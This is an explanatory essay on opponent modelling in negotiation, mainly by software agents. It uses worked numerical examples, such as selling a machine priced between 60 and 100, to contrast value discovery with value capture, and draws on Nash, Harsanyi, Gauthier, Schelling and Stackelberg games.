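# Extraction or agreement: what happens when AI systems model the other party's strategy

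## What separates finding a deal from taking the gains?

Opponent modelling means estimating what another party wants, will accept or will do next, and choosing one's own moves accordingly. Good poker players do it. So do the software agents that computer scientists have built since the late 1990s to haggle over prices and contracts, and language models can now do it when people use them to negotiate, trade or play a repeated game. Researchers describe it both as a way to find deals that both sides want but a less perceptive negotiator would miss, and as a way for an agent to find out how much it can take from the other side.

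The term "opponent model" suggests taking the gains rather than finding a deal, but *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, points out that such models can benefit both parties. A more neutral term is "counterpart model", meaning an agent's estimate of the other party.

### One sale and its possible prices

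Suppose a seller can supply a machine at a cost of 60, and a buyer would get 100 worth of use from it. If they trade, they are 40 better off in total. Economists call this gain the surplus. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. These always add up to 40, so the price only determines how the surplus is divided.

Each party has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept before walking away. The seller's is a price of 60 and the buyer's is 100. These values depend on the alternatives. If the buyer could get an identical machine elsewhere for 90, he would refuse to pay this seller more than 90, and the surplus from their deal would drop to 30. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. With no other machine for sale, both gain nothing if that happens.

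A price of 80 splits the surplus evenly, 20 each. A price of 99 gives the seller 39 and the buyer 1. A buyer who cared only about his own gain would still accept, because 1 is better than no deal.

By the usual test of a good deal, Pareto efficiency, a price of 99 is no worse than 80. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every price from 60 to 100 passes, because any change in the price takes from one party exactly what it gives to the other. Choosing 80 over the other prices requires a further principle.

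The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known standard for dividing the gains from a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he asked what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people, and set conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would leave both better off. If they would choose a deal from a wide range of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. If their positions are mirror images, their gains should be equal. The units used to measure each person's satisfaction should make no difference. Nash proved that the only deal meeting these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured relative to having no deal.

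For the machine, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p). Its slope, 160 − 2p, is zero at p = 80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. The product is 300 at a price of 90 and 39 at 99. As Nash noted, when money is a fair measure of satisfaction for both sides, the solution gives each the same profit.

Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's tastes. So 80 is the price when neither side has an edge, which makes it a reasonable benchmark for an even deal but a poor forecast of what happens when only one side can read the other.

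*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of four axioms than Nash's and reaches a different solution, also unique. Both solutions give 80 for the machine, because any rule that treats the two parties alike and wastes nothing must do so. In less symmetrical cases the two can differ, so whether someone took "more than an even share" depends partly on which axioms one chooses.

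Sales with a single price also leave out half of what negotiators do, which is value discovery, or finding deals that create more surplus. Nash's example was a barter between two men, Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. Nash listed what each object is worth to each man; Jack's pen, for instance, is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill. In the solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On Nash's figures Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but the two scales are arbitrary, so this does not show that Bill did better. Neither man could find this swap without some idea of what the other values.

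But from the same list, Bill could instead give only the book and the whip for the same three objects. Bill would then gain 16 and Jack would gain 2. This swap is also Pareto efficient. Value capture means securing a larger share of the gains, and Bill needs no extra information to move from the first swap to the second.

In game theory, a best response is the move that leaves a self-interested party best off, given what it expects the other party to do. If the seller of the machine expects the buyer to accept any price below 100, and prices are whole numbers, her best response is to ask for 99. If she expects him to walk out at any price above 80, her best response is to ask for 80.

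An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A seller who refuses to go below 99 and a buyer who refuses to go above 99 are in equilibrium, but so are a seller and buyer who both set their limit at 61, so equilibrium alone does not determine the price.

### What "extraction" can mean

Extraction means using knowledge about the counterpart to take more than an even bargain would give. Some of the outcomes it covers are much more harmful than others.

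The mildest form of extraction is a lopsided share of a fixed surplus. The machine sells at 99, the total surplus is still 40, and the buyer is 1 better off than without the deal. An outsider who cared only about the total would not object.

A negotiator can also gain in a way that shrinks the total, most easily by delaying. The survey by Baarslag and colleagues gives a common formula for how delay reduces a deal's value. A deal struck at time t is worth its original value multiplied by δ to the power t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.5, and the seller has worked out that the buyer must settle by the halfway point while she can wait. She stalls until then and gets a price of 95, when an immediate deal would have been at 80. The delay multiplies both sides' gains by about 0.71. Her gain is 35 × 0.71, or roughly 24.7, so she still does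 better than the 20 she would have gained from an immediate deal. The buyer's gain falls from 20 to about 3.5, and their combined gain falls from 40 to about 28.3.

In the third outcome, the counterpart ends up worse off than with no deal. At a price of 105 the buyer loses 5 and the seller gains 45. The total is still 40, so the buyer can lose without the surplus shrinking. A buyer who knows what the machine is worth to him and is free to leave will never pay 105. He would pay it only if he believed a false claim about the machine, or if the seller threatened to make him worse off for refusing. Nash's simple case excludes threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

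In game theory, "exploitation" means profiting from a predictable weakness. A poker player who exploits a rival's habit of folding too often does nothing wrong. In ethics, the word means taking unfair advantage of someone. Whether the sale at 99 qualifies is open to moral argument, because the buyer agreed to it and gained from it.

### How software estimates the other side

A negotiating program rarely has the full knowledge that Nash assumed, so its designers have to decide what to estimate. Baarslag and colleagues found that all the work up to 2014 focused on four properties of the counterpart: which offers it will accept (in a sale over price alone, its reservation value), its deadline, its preferences across the issues under discussion, and its bidding strategy, which is the rule it uses to make its next offer.

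The evidence is mostly the offers themselves. The oldest and most popular way of estimating a reservation value, which the survey credits to Zeng and Sycara, uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis about the counterpart, E is what it has just done, and P(H | E) is the probability of H after seeing E. In the machine sale, suppose the seller does not know the buyer's limit. From past sales, she thinks it is equally likely to be 85 or 100, and she knows that buyers with a limit of 100 open at 70 about 60% of the time, while buyers with a limit of 85 usually open lower and offer 70 only 20% of the time. If the buyer opens at 70, the probability that his limit is 100 rises from one half to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), which is three quarters.

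If the seller can name one final price, that offer changes which price she should choose. Before it, a price of 84 was certain to sell and would gain her 24, while 99 would sell half the time, for an average gain of 19.5. After it, 99 sells three times in four, for an average gain of 29.25, so she should ask for 99. The buyer's opening offer has cost him 15, and he has no way of knowing that.

Negotiations over several issues need other methods, because there is no single limit to find. Many are based on the assumption that people give ground first on whatever they care about least. According to the survey, Niemann and Lang measure how far the counterpart has moved on each issue between one offer and the next, as a fraction c, and set that issue's weight to 1 − c. The frequency method is cruder and very popular in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between negotiating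 programs. The program counts how often each option appears in the counterpart's offers. The counterpart probably likes an option that appears often, and probably cares little about an issue on which its offers keep changing.

Hindriks and Tykhonov's more ambitious program lists possible rankings of the issues, combines each ranking with possible shapes for how the counterpart values the options within an issue, and treats every combination as a hypothesis. It assumes that the counterpart concedes over time, though at an unknown pace. When an offer arrives, the program calculates its value to the counterpart under each hypothesis and compares that value with what a conceding negotiator should be asking for by then. Hypotheses that fit become more probable. The number of hypotheses is a problem because n issues have n! possible rankings, which is more than three million for ten issues. Hindriks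 and Tykhonov's faster version learns the weights and the valuations separately, and several competition entrants adopted it.

All of these methods rely on strong assumptions. The techniques for finding reservation values mostly require a single issue and a counterpart whose type of strategy is already known. A counterpart can also change its behaviour in response to the offers it receives, which makes its strategy what the survey calls a "moving target". The estimates can be badly wrong, and a seller who overestimates the buyer's limit can lose the deal. If the buyer who opened at 70 had a limit of 85 after all, a final offer of 99 loses a surplus of 25.

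### One estimate, two uses

Researchers were fairly open about their mixed reasons for building these models. Baarslag and colleagues list win-win agreements among the motives, along with lower negotiating costs from fewer failed talks. Another motive is protection, because a program that never adapts becomes predictable and, over enough rounds, exploitable in the game-theoretic sense, while one that models its rival can adjust. But they also list estimating the counterpart's reservation value to deduce "the best possible outcome that the opponent will settle for", and estimating its deadline to win concessions by stalling. The first tactic can lead to the sale at 99, and the second to the delayed sale at 95.

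The survey also reports experiments in which programs that modeled their counterparts reached more efficient outcomes than human negotiators did. This is good evidence of value discovery but no evidence about how the gains were shared, because a deal that gives one side 80 is as efficient as one that gives it 99.

Adding a second issue to the machine sale shows both uses together. Fast delivery would cost the seller 5 and is worth 15 to the buyer, who has not mentioned it. His offers have varied on everything except the delivery date, so the seller infers that the date matters to him. By offering fast delivery, she raises the surplus from 40 to 50. An even split now puts the price at 90, and each side gains 25. She could instead charge 114 and gain 49. The buyer may have kept quiet about delivery because he feared this. Baarslag and colleagues note that negotiators often hide their preferences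 to avoid exploitation, even when sharing them would help both sides. By partly overcoming that problem, a counterpart model also partly removes the protection that silence gave.

Better estimates do not settle whether a system is finding a deal or taking the gains. For example, four buyers might all open at 70 for the machine without the delivery option. In line with the probabilities above, three would have a limit of 100 and one a limit of 85, and each would accept any price below his limit.

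| How the seller sets her price | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 for everyone | 96 | 49 | 145 |
| 99 for everyone | 117 | 3 | 120 |
| One below each buyer's limit | 141 | 4 | 145 |
| Halfway between her cost and each buyer's limit | 72.5 | 72.5 | 145 |

With the rough model, the seller charges everyone 99 and takes more for herself, but the fourth buyer walks away, which destroys 25 of surplus. A perfect model lets her sell to him as well. The total surplus recovers, and nearly all of it goes to her. The last two rows require the same knowledge and differ only in what the seller wants. A seller who best-responds to her model will always choose the third row.

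The buyers in the table are passive, but real counterparts can build models of their own. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the Nash solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player chooses his own moves. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) considers two players who each hold probabilistic beliefs about what the other will choose and maximise their own expected gain without trying to be fair. If the way they form those beliefs meets three conditions, their best choices produce the Nash solution, which for the machine is 80. The conditions apply to both players' beliefs, so the result may not hold when the seller can predict the buyer but the buyer cannot predict her. This leaves open whether modelling the counterpart favours finding a deal, favours taking the gains, or is neutral between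 them.

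## Does best-responding to a predicted counterpart differ in kind from bargaining?

In 1982 *Management Science* published a dispute about how much a player needs to know about the other side before choosing a move. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player in a game faces the same problem as anyone deciding under uncertainty. She should estimate the probability of each move the counterpart might make, use those probabilities to calculate the average payoff of each of her own options, and choose the option with the highest average.

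These subjective probabilities are her own degrees of belief, and Kadane and Larkey thought that no rule of rationality could tell her what they ought to be. According to Levi's summary of their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), whether the counterpart is rational and whether he thinks she is are questions of fact, just like what he wants. She should answer them from whatever evidence she has about how he behaves. Two players could both follow this advice and still not reach an equilibrium.

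The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with a comment, also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, which objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. If both players are rational and expect each other to be, she knows that her counterpart is working out what she will do and choosing a good reply to it, which his record may not show. Harsanyi thought that game theory could help players form sensible expectations even when they doubted each other's rationality.

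The two sides disagreed about how to treat another person in a decision. In parametric choice, the player treats her counterpart as part of the environment, like the weather or a price list, and adapts to him. In strategic choice, she treats him as someone who is also choosing, partly based on what he thinks she will do. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, the philosopher Spohn gives a blunt version of the parametric view, in which other people are parts of the outer world like anything else, "though certainly rather complicated and often very dear ones", and the rational thing is to maximise expected utility.

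In *Rational Choice*, a survey of economics and philosophy, Sugden (1991) calls it a fundamental error to treat a fully rational counterpart this way. A meteorologist can support a forecast of rain with climate records, air pressures and a theory that connects them. A player forecasting a perfectly rational counterpart's move must first forecast what the counterpart expects her to do, which depends on what the counterpart thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. But Sugden also says that nobody is entitled to assume that real players have this perfect knowledge of each other's rationality. His objection therefore does little to weaken Kadane and Larkey's advice when the counterpart is an ordinary person with a long record of past deals.

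### Dividing 100

In the Nash demand game, the simplest version of Nash's model of negotiation, two players have 100 to share. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

If she predicts that he will demand 50, her best response is 50, because 49 would leave 1 unclaimed and 51 would leave her with nothing. If she predicts 20, her best response is 80. Both outcomes are equilibria, and so is every other pair of demands that adds up to 100. There is also an equilibrium in which both demand 100 and get nothing, because neither can gain by demanding less alone.

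Her prediction is exactly right in both the even split and the lopsided one, so we cannot infer from a counterpart model's accuracy which kind of deal its user will reach.

Her demand for 80 also doesn't seem to take anything from him. He gets 20 whether she demands 80 or 50, and if she demands 50, the remaining 30 goes to waste. Any complaint he has must be about why he asked for so little. He may have expected her to demand 80, because people in her position usually do or because she had visibly committed to it before he chose.

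Harsanyi's extra information does not rule out the lopsided outcome. She demands 80 because she expects him to demand 20, he has good reason to demand 20 if he expects her to demand 80, and so on. Game theorists call a strategy rationalisable when an endless chain of this kind supports it. Sugden points out that such a chain is consistent but cannot explain why a player chose that strategy, because in games like this one other chains support other strategies equally well. Both players might adopt the chain that supports 80 and get nothing, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

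Harsanyi's objection is much stronger for poker than for sharing a surplus. Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, count a player's beliefs as rational if the players start from the same prior probabilities and it is common knowledge that they are rational. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, only one expected payoff meets this standard. In the demand game, every division of the 100 meets it, so a player can rationally expect 80, 50 or 20. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later worked out rules for choosing among equilibria, which lead to 50 each in the demand game, as Nash's conditions do. But Sugden sees no proof that every game has a uniquely rational solution.

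### Betting on a person

Decision theorists define subjective probability with bets. If someone is indifferent between getting a dollar if it rains and having a 30% chance of a dollar, her probability of rain is 30%. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, show that this method breaks down when the bet is on a counterpart's move. A bet on rain doesn't affect the weather, but a bet on the counterpart's move gives her a new stake in the game, and he may play differently because of it.

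In their example, two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets 7. If both choose Low, each gets 1. If the choices differ, both get nothing, so one would expect both to choose High. Each player then gets a side bet that pays 8 whenever the other chooses Low. Both choosing High still gives each player 7, but both choosing Low now gives each 9. If the choices differ, the player who chose High gets 8 and the other gets nothing.

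The bets leave every best response unchanged. With or without them, a player should choose Low only if the chance that the other player chooses Low is above 7/8. But the bets change the outcome that is best for both from High to Low, and Harsanyi and Selten's rules recommend High without the bets and Low with them.

Aumann and Dreze avoid the difficulty by having the player rank only her own moves and lotteries over the game's possible outcomes. They prove that if her rankings are consistent, she will choose as if she had given each of the counterpart's moves a probability and maximised her expected payoff. They conclude that the same basic logic governs decisions against nature and decisions in games.

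This supports Kadane and Larkey on the decision rule, but Aumann and Dreze quote the economist Marco Mariotti, who thought that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory". By contrast, Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) hold in *Elicitation for games* that finding a player's probabilities for an opponent's moves is exactly the same task as finding her probabilities for any other uncertain event. But they allow that the probability of the event may depend on what she does, which matters a great deal once the counterpart can react.

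### Bargaining advice that starts from a forecast

Practical advice on negotiation has long relied on predicting the other party's moves. Aumann and Dreze trace the idea to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who suggested in *Games and Decisions* (1957) that a player could estimate an adversary's moves from the structure of the game and "psychological" information about him, then choose the best response to that estimate.

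Raiffa developed this approach in *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, published in the same year as the *Management Science* dispute. The field that grew from it, negotiation analysis, advises one side using the best available description of how the other side will behave, without assuming that the other side is fully rational. In the demand game, for example, an adviser who has watched many players might estimate that six in ten will demand 50, three in ten will demand 40 and one in ten will demand 20. A client who demands 50 is then sure of getting it. A demand of 60 succeeds four times in ten, for an average of 24, and a demand of 80 succeeds once in ten, for an average of 8. The adviser recommends demanding 50 because it has the highest average payoff, not because it is fair.

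A client who follows this advice is best-responding to a prediction, and few people would say she has stopped bargaining. So prediction is clearly part of skilled bargaining. Raiffa's work gives weaker support to the claim that bargaining is only prediction, because negotiators also make proposals, give reasons and need the other side's consent.

### Two agents with the same forecast

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), describes an agent who can make the same prediction as a best-responder but act differently. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A best-responder who predicts cooperation will defect, whereas Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people he expects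 to cooperate, even though he would do better by defecting. Gauthier also thinks such a person should cooperate only on roughly fair terms.

Constrained maximisers need forecasts too. Gauthier gives a payoff of 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 when both cooperate, 1/3 when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that one of them cooperates with a best-responder who defects. Then a constrained maximiser does better on average than a best-responder if

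p / q > (r + 1) / r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they get fooled to do better than best-responders. If they recognise each other with probability p = 0.8 and get fooled with probability q = 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and a best-responder 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the best-responder does better. Gauthier's constrained maximiser therefore depends on a good model of the counterpart, and differs from the best-responder in how he uses it.

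Sugden doubts that anyone can become a constrained maximiser for the sake of the rewards. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight on Monday, she intends to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money even if she never drinks it. Once Tuesday comes, someone who looks only at future consequences has no reason to drink, and because she knows this on Monday, she cannot intend to. Someone who does what she has resolved to do can form the intention and win the money. The first person can see that the second does better, but if gain is her only reason to be resolute, it also gives her a reason to break her resolution on Tuesday. Sugden calls this a stalemate, though he sees nothing irrational in just being resolute. On his account, Gauthier's difference is real for people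 who already have the disposition, but others cannot reason their way into it from self-interest alone.

Sugden also distinguishes advice to one player from advice to both. Two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. If both press red they win £10 each, if both press white they win £100 each, and otherwise they win nothing. A player who asks "What should I do, given what the other will do?" cannot prove that she should press white, because that depends on the other person, who faces the same uncertainty. If she asks what the two of them should do, the answer is obviously white. Similarly, a best-responder in the demand game asks what the other player will demand, while two people who treat the 100 as a joint problem ask how to divide it. Sugden admits that reasoning on behalf of both players could subvert conventional game theory, since it can also recommend cooperation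 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Managing people and addressing them

Some philosophers locate the difference in how the parties relate to each other, whatever the payoffs. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas contrasts strategic action, in which a person tries to influence others in order to get what he wants, with communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding that each can accept for good reasons. He uses "strategic" more broadly than game theorists do. Kadane and Larkey's player and Harsanyi's player both act strategically in his sense, because both want to know what the counterpart will do and neither tries to convince the counterpart of anything.

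Habermas, though, counts some bargaining as strategic rather than communicative. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) distinguishes a consensus, which rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, from a compromise, which the parties can accept for different reasons. Haggling over the price of a machine leads to a compromise at best. On this view, much ordinary bargaining already resembles best-responding.

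P. F. Strawson, in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), contrasts two attitudes we can take towards a person. In the participant attitude we can resent him, thank him or argue with him. In the objective attitude we see him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson grants that we can negotiate with a person even if our attitude to him is wholly objective, but denies that we can really reason with him.

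In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall asks what kind of reason we give someone when we make a demand of him. If a man is standing on your foot, you might get him to move by making him feel sorry about the pain. You could also tell him to move because he has no right to be there, but this gives him a reason only if you have the authority to demand it and he is answerable to you.

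Darwall's distinction applies when a buyer protests that 99 is an unfair price. A seller who is only forecasting treats the protest as evidence about whether he will walk out, and has no further use for it once she decides he will not. A seller who thinks she is answerable to him has to respond to the protest, even if she is certain he will pay. She may still charge 99, but she owes him a reason. Better forecasts do not remove this difference, but it is not the same as the difference between predicting and bargaining, because hard bargainers have always ignored such protests.

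### Binmore's reply

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that strategic optimisation covers bargaining too. In the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), he follows Nash in treating proposals, threats and promises as moves in a game. If a player can make a binding promise, the theorist should include that move in the game and work out the equilibria again. Binmore objects that Gauthier gives his players dispositions that others can read, but still treats the game as an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Players whose dispositions could be read would be playing a different game, in which cooperation might well be a best response.

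Games like the demand game have many equilibria, and people need some way of settling on one. Binmore also argues that evolution and culture have given us a sense of fairness that helps us do this. On this account, people who insist on an even split are using a shared custom to coordinate, and each of them is still best-responding. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf 2018) likewise treats bargaining solutions as conventions, which can emerge when people learn from experience and gravitate towards prominent options. One advantage of this view is that people need to know less than the usual theory of rational bargaining requires, which Vanderschraaf thinks is too much.

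This explains well how a norm of even division could arise and persist among self-interested people. It works less well as a reply to Strawson and Darwall, because people can follow a norm without thinking strategically even if it has a strategic origin. Nash was also less confident in the method than Binmore's argument requires, acknowledging in 1953 that no formal game could include every possible bargaining device as a move.

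### When each side models the other

Best-responding to a forecast can go badly wrong when both players do it, because each may expect the other to be the one who settles for 20. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) gives each player a weight λ on the possibility that the counterpart is naive, and a weight of 1 − λ on the possibility that he is as sophisticated as she is. She chooses the strategy s that maximises

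λ × (payoff of s against a naive player) + (1 − λ) × (payoff of s against a sophisticated one)

λ runs from Harsanyi's picture at 0, where she plays an ordinary equilibrium, to Kadane and Larkey's at 1, where she takes the other party's type of behaviour as fixed and chooses her best response to it.

Suppose that in the demand game naive players always demand 20 and sophisticated players expect each other to demand 50. Let λ be the probability a sophisticated player assigns to facing a naive one. She expects a demand of 50 to succeed against either type, while a demand of 80 succeeds only against a naive player and earns 80λ on average. So she should demand 50 if λ is below 5/8 and 80 if it is above. If two sophisticated players each put λ at 0.7, both will demand 80 and get nothing, because each is best-responding to a wrong belief about the other.

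Experience can correct such beliefs. In the economist Peyton Young's model of bargaining, people from two groups meet repeatedly, look at a sample of past demands and choose the best reply to it. Over time they settle on a convention that matches a version of the Nash solution, in which the group that sees more of the past has more bargaining power. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds cleverer players who expect the other side to choose its demands this way and choose the best reply to that. This helps them in some cases, but when everyone is equally informed about past play, the Nash solution still emerges.

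Nash got the same result from the demand game more simply, by making both players slightly unsure how much there is to share. Let h be the probability that their combined demands are feasible, and suppose h falls smoothly as the total rises. A player who demands x expects a payoff of x × h. She should raise her demand until the gain from asking for a little more, h, equals the loss from the extra risk, which is x times the rate at which h is falling. The other player does the same calculation with his demand y. Since h and its rate of fall are the same for both, x must equal y. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 50.

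None of these players cares about fairness or wants to reach an understanding. They split evenly because they are in the same position and know the same things. So if best-responding differs from bargaining in who gets what, that difference largely disappears in these models once the two sides are equally well informed. That leaves the case where only one side can forecast.

### When the counterpart can reply

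A written demand is final, but in most negotiations the other side can respond. Suppose a counterpart would demand 20 if left alone but 50 if he sees her ask for 80. Her forecast of 20 is accurate until she acts on it by asking for 80. The two demands are then incompatible and she gets nothing, so she should ask for 50. Kadane and his colleagues can easily handle this because they allow the probability of his move to depend on hers. She has to forecast how he will reply to each demand she might make, instead of a single move, and once she does, parametric and strategic choice lead her to the same demand.

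Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, described in 1930 how two such people might negotiate. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, explain that the process he described ends at the Nash solution. Suppose the seller, whom the machine costs 60, asks for 95, and the buyer, who values it at 100, offers 70. The seller gains 10 if she accepts his offer and 35 if she holds out successfully, so holding out is worthwhile unless she thinks the risk of the talks failing is more than 25/35, or about 71%. The buyer gains 5 if he accepts her offer and 30 if he holds out successfully, so he will tolerate a risk of up to 25/30, or about 83%. Since the seller is less willing to risk failure, she makes the next concession.

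She only has to concede enough to make the buyer less willing than she is to risk a breakdown. At a price of 89, she will tolerate a risk of about 66% and he will tolerate about 63%, so he concedes next. He raises his offer to 72, she comes down to 87, and they continue until they meet at 80.

In Zeuthen's original version, each side assumes that the other can only accept the current offer or walk out. Dias and Vetschera let both sides accept, counter or quit, so they have to model each side's expectations explicitly. Even in Zeuthen's cruder version, two people who treat each other as little more than a risk of breakdown arrive at the even price. But they need to know each other's gains to do so, and the process would not protect a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit if the seller knew his.

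The ability to reply therefore produces much of the restraint that Gauthier wanted from constrained maximisers. The difference he describes is clearest when the counterpart can no longer reply. Suppose the seller and buyer have agreed on 80 and the buyer has paid a non-refundable deposit of 10. No court will enforce the deal, and the two will never meet again. A best-responding seller would now demand 109 in total. The buyer would pay, because he would lose 9 on the machine but 10 by walking away. A constrained maximiser with the same forecast would still sell for 80. Binmore could fairly answer that most sales are not like this, because contracts and reputations give the buyer further moves.

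## Who gains when one side can predict the other?

A seller who knows that a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine can sell it for 99 if she can name one price and refuse to negotiate. The same knowledge helps her much less if he can make a counteroffer.

The economists Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens when two people who know each other's limits take turns making offers. Suppose each refusal multiplies the remaining surplus by δ, a number less than 1, and let x be the share the proposer can get. The responder will accept any share that matches what he would get by refusing and making the next offer, which is δx. So 1 − x = δx, and x = 1/(1 + δ). If each refusal shrinks the surplus by 10%, a seller who goes first gets about 53% of the surplus of 40, for a price of about 81. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* show that the split approaches half and half as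 δ approaches 1. This seller knows the buyer's limit as well as the seller who got 99 did, but she gets less because she cannot end the negotiation.

Even sellers who can end the bargaining with a final offer rarely get a price as high as 99. In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* notes that many experiments have contradicted game theory's prediction that the first player will take nearly everything. People often reject a small share even though they then get nothing. Suppose that the item is worth 60 to the seller, and that 40% of buyers would accept a price of 99 and 95% would accept 85. She gains 15.6 on average by asking for 99 and 23.75 by asking for 85. If she models these buyers accurately, she will ask for less than if she assumes they care only about money.

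### Binding oneself

A buyer can do much better than this if he visibly binds himself to refuse any price above 65. A seller who predicts him perfectly knows that asking for 66 will lose the sale, so she asks for 65, which gives her 5 and him 35. If she predicted him badly and took his refusal for a bluff, she might hold out for 80, and both would get nothing. So his commitment works best against a seller who is good at predicting him.

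Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so wouldn't prove it, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, which is more than it is worth to him, so his refusal is sincere. The buyer of the machine could similarly agree to forfeit 40 if he paid more than 65. Buying at 66 would then leave him 6 worse off than walking away.

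Schelling saw several ways for this to fail. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Since the third party collects nothing at that price, he should take the money. The seller could also commit first. If each side knows the other's limit and anyone can make a binding offer, the first firm offer wins. If the buyer and seller bargain by letter, both may commit before either hears from the other, and no sale takes place even though both wanted one.

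In that situation it helps to be unable to receive messages, because a commitment influences only people who notice it and can work out its consequences. If the other side knows its commitment will not be received, it has to be the one to hold back. Schelling also notes that a threat of mutual destruction has no effect on an adversary "too unintelligent to comprehend it".

His other examples are more practical than the bet. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may stir up their members to insist on $2, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they settled for less. Government negotiators may point to a law that the legislature will not have time to change. Some parties can commit themselves in this way much more easily than others. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others, but an employer with a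 single plant cannot make that argument.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists study commitments like these as Stackelberg games, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets of this kind in the 1930s. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses his best response. To find her best move, the leader predicts his reply to each move she could make and picks the one that leads to the best outcome for her.

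Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and it sells at a price of 120 minus their total output. If they choose their output at the same time, each produces 40 in equilibrium, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. If one firm chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding, the leader should produce 60. The follower's best response is 30, the price falls to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900.

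The follower knows exactly what the leader has done, yet he earns little more than half of what he would if both chose at once. He could punish her by producing 40 anyway, but that would cut his own profit to 800. The leader needs to commit to her output as well as predict his response. If she could secretly change her output after he had settled on 30, she would cut it to 45 and earn 2,025. If he knew that she could do this, he would not believe her announcement of 60, and they would be back to 40 each.

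Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues use games like this one to show that information can have negative value. The follower would be better off if he could not see the leader's move and she knew that he could not. A leader gains by predicting the other player's response, but a follower who foresees a move that is already fixed can only adapt to it.

### Information that hurts the person who has it

This cannot happen to someone making a decision alone. A result by the statistician David Blackwell implies that a person facing nature never does worse on average with more information. Suppose a farmer can see a weather forecast s before choosing an action a that gives her a payoff u. Then

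Σ P(s) × max over a of E[u(a) | s] ≥ max over a of E[u(a)]

The left side is her expected payoff if she chooses the best action for each forecast, and the right side is her expected payoff if she chooses one action without seeing any. The left side cannot be smaller, because she can always ignore the forecast and act as she would have without it. Ignoring information does not protect the follower in the same way. He could ignore the leader's output of 60 and produce 40, but she has already chosen 60 because she knew he would see it and produce less.

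Information can also hurt everyone who receives it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and his neighbour harvests 100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, both will agree to pool their harvests and split them equally, so that each is certain of 50. If someone publishes a perfect forecast before they sign, the farmer expecting the good harvest will refuse. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk.

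Hirshleifer also distinguished the value of knowledge to its owner from its value to society. A trader who learns next year's weather early can buy grain before the price rises. His profit comes from the people who sold to him, and if nobody plants differently as a result, there is no more grain than before. A seller who learns that a buyer will pay up to 100, when the two would have agreed on 80 anyway, gains in the same way.

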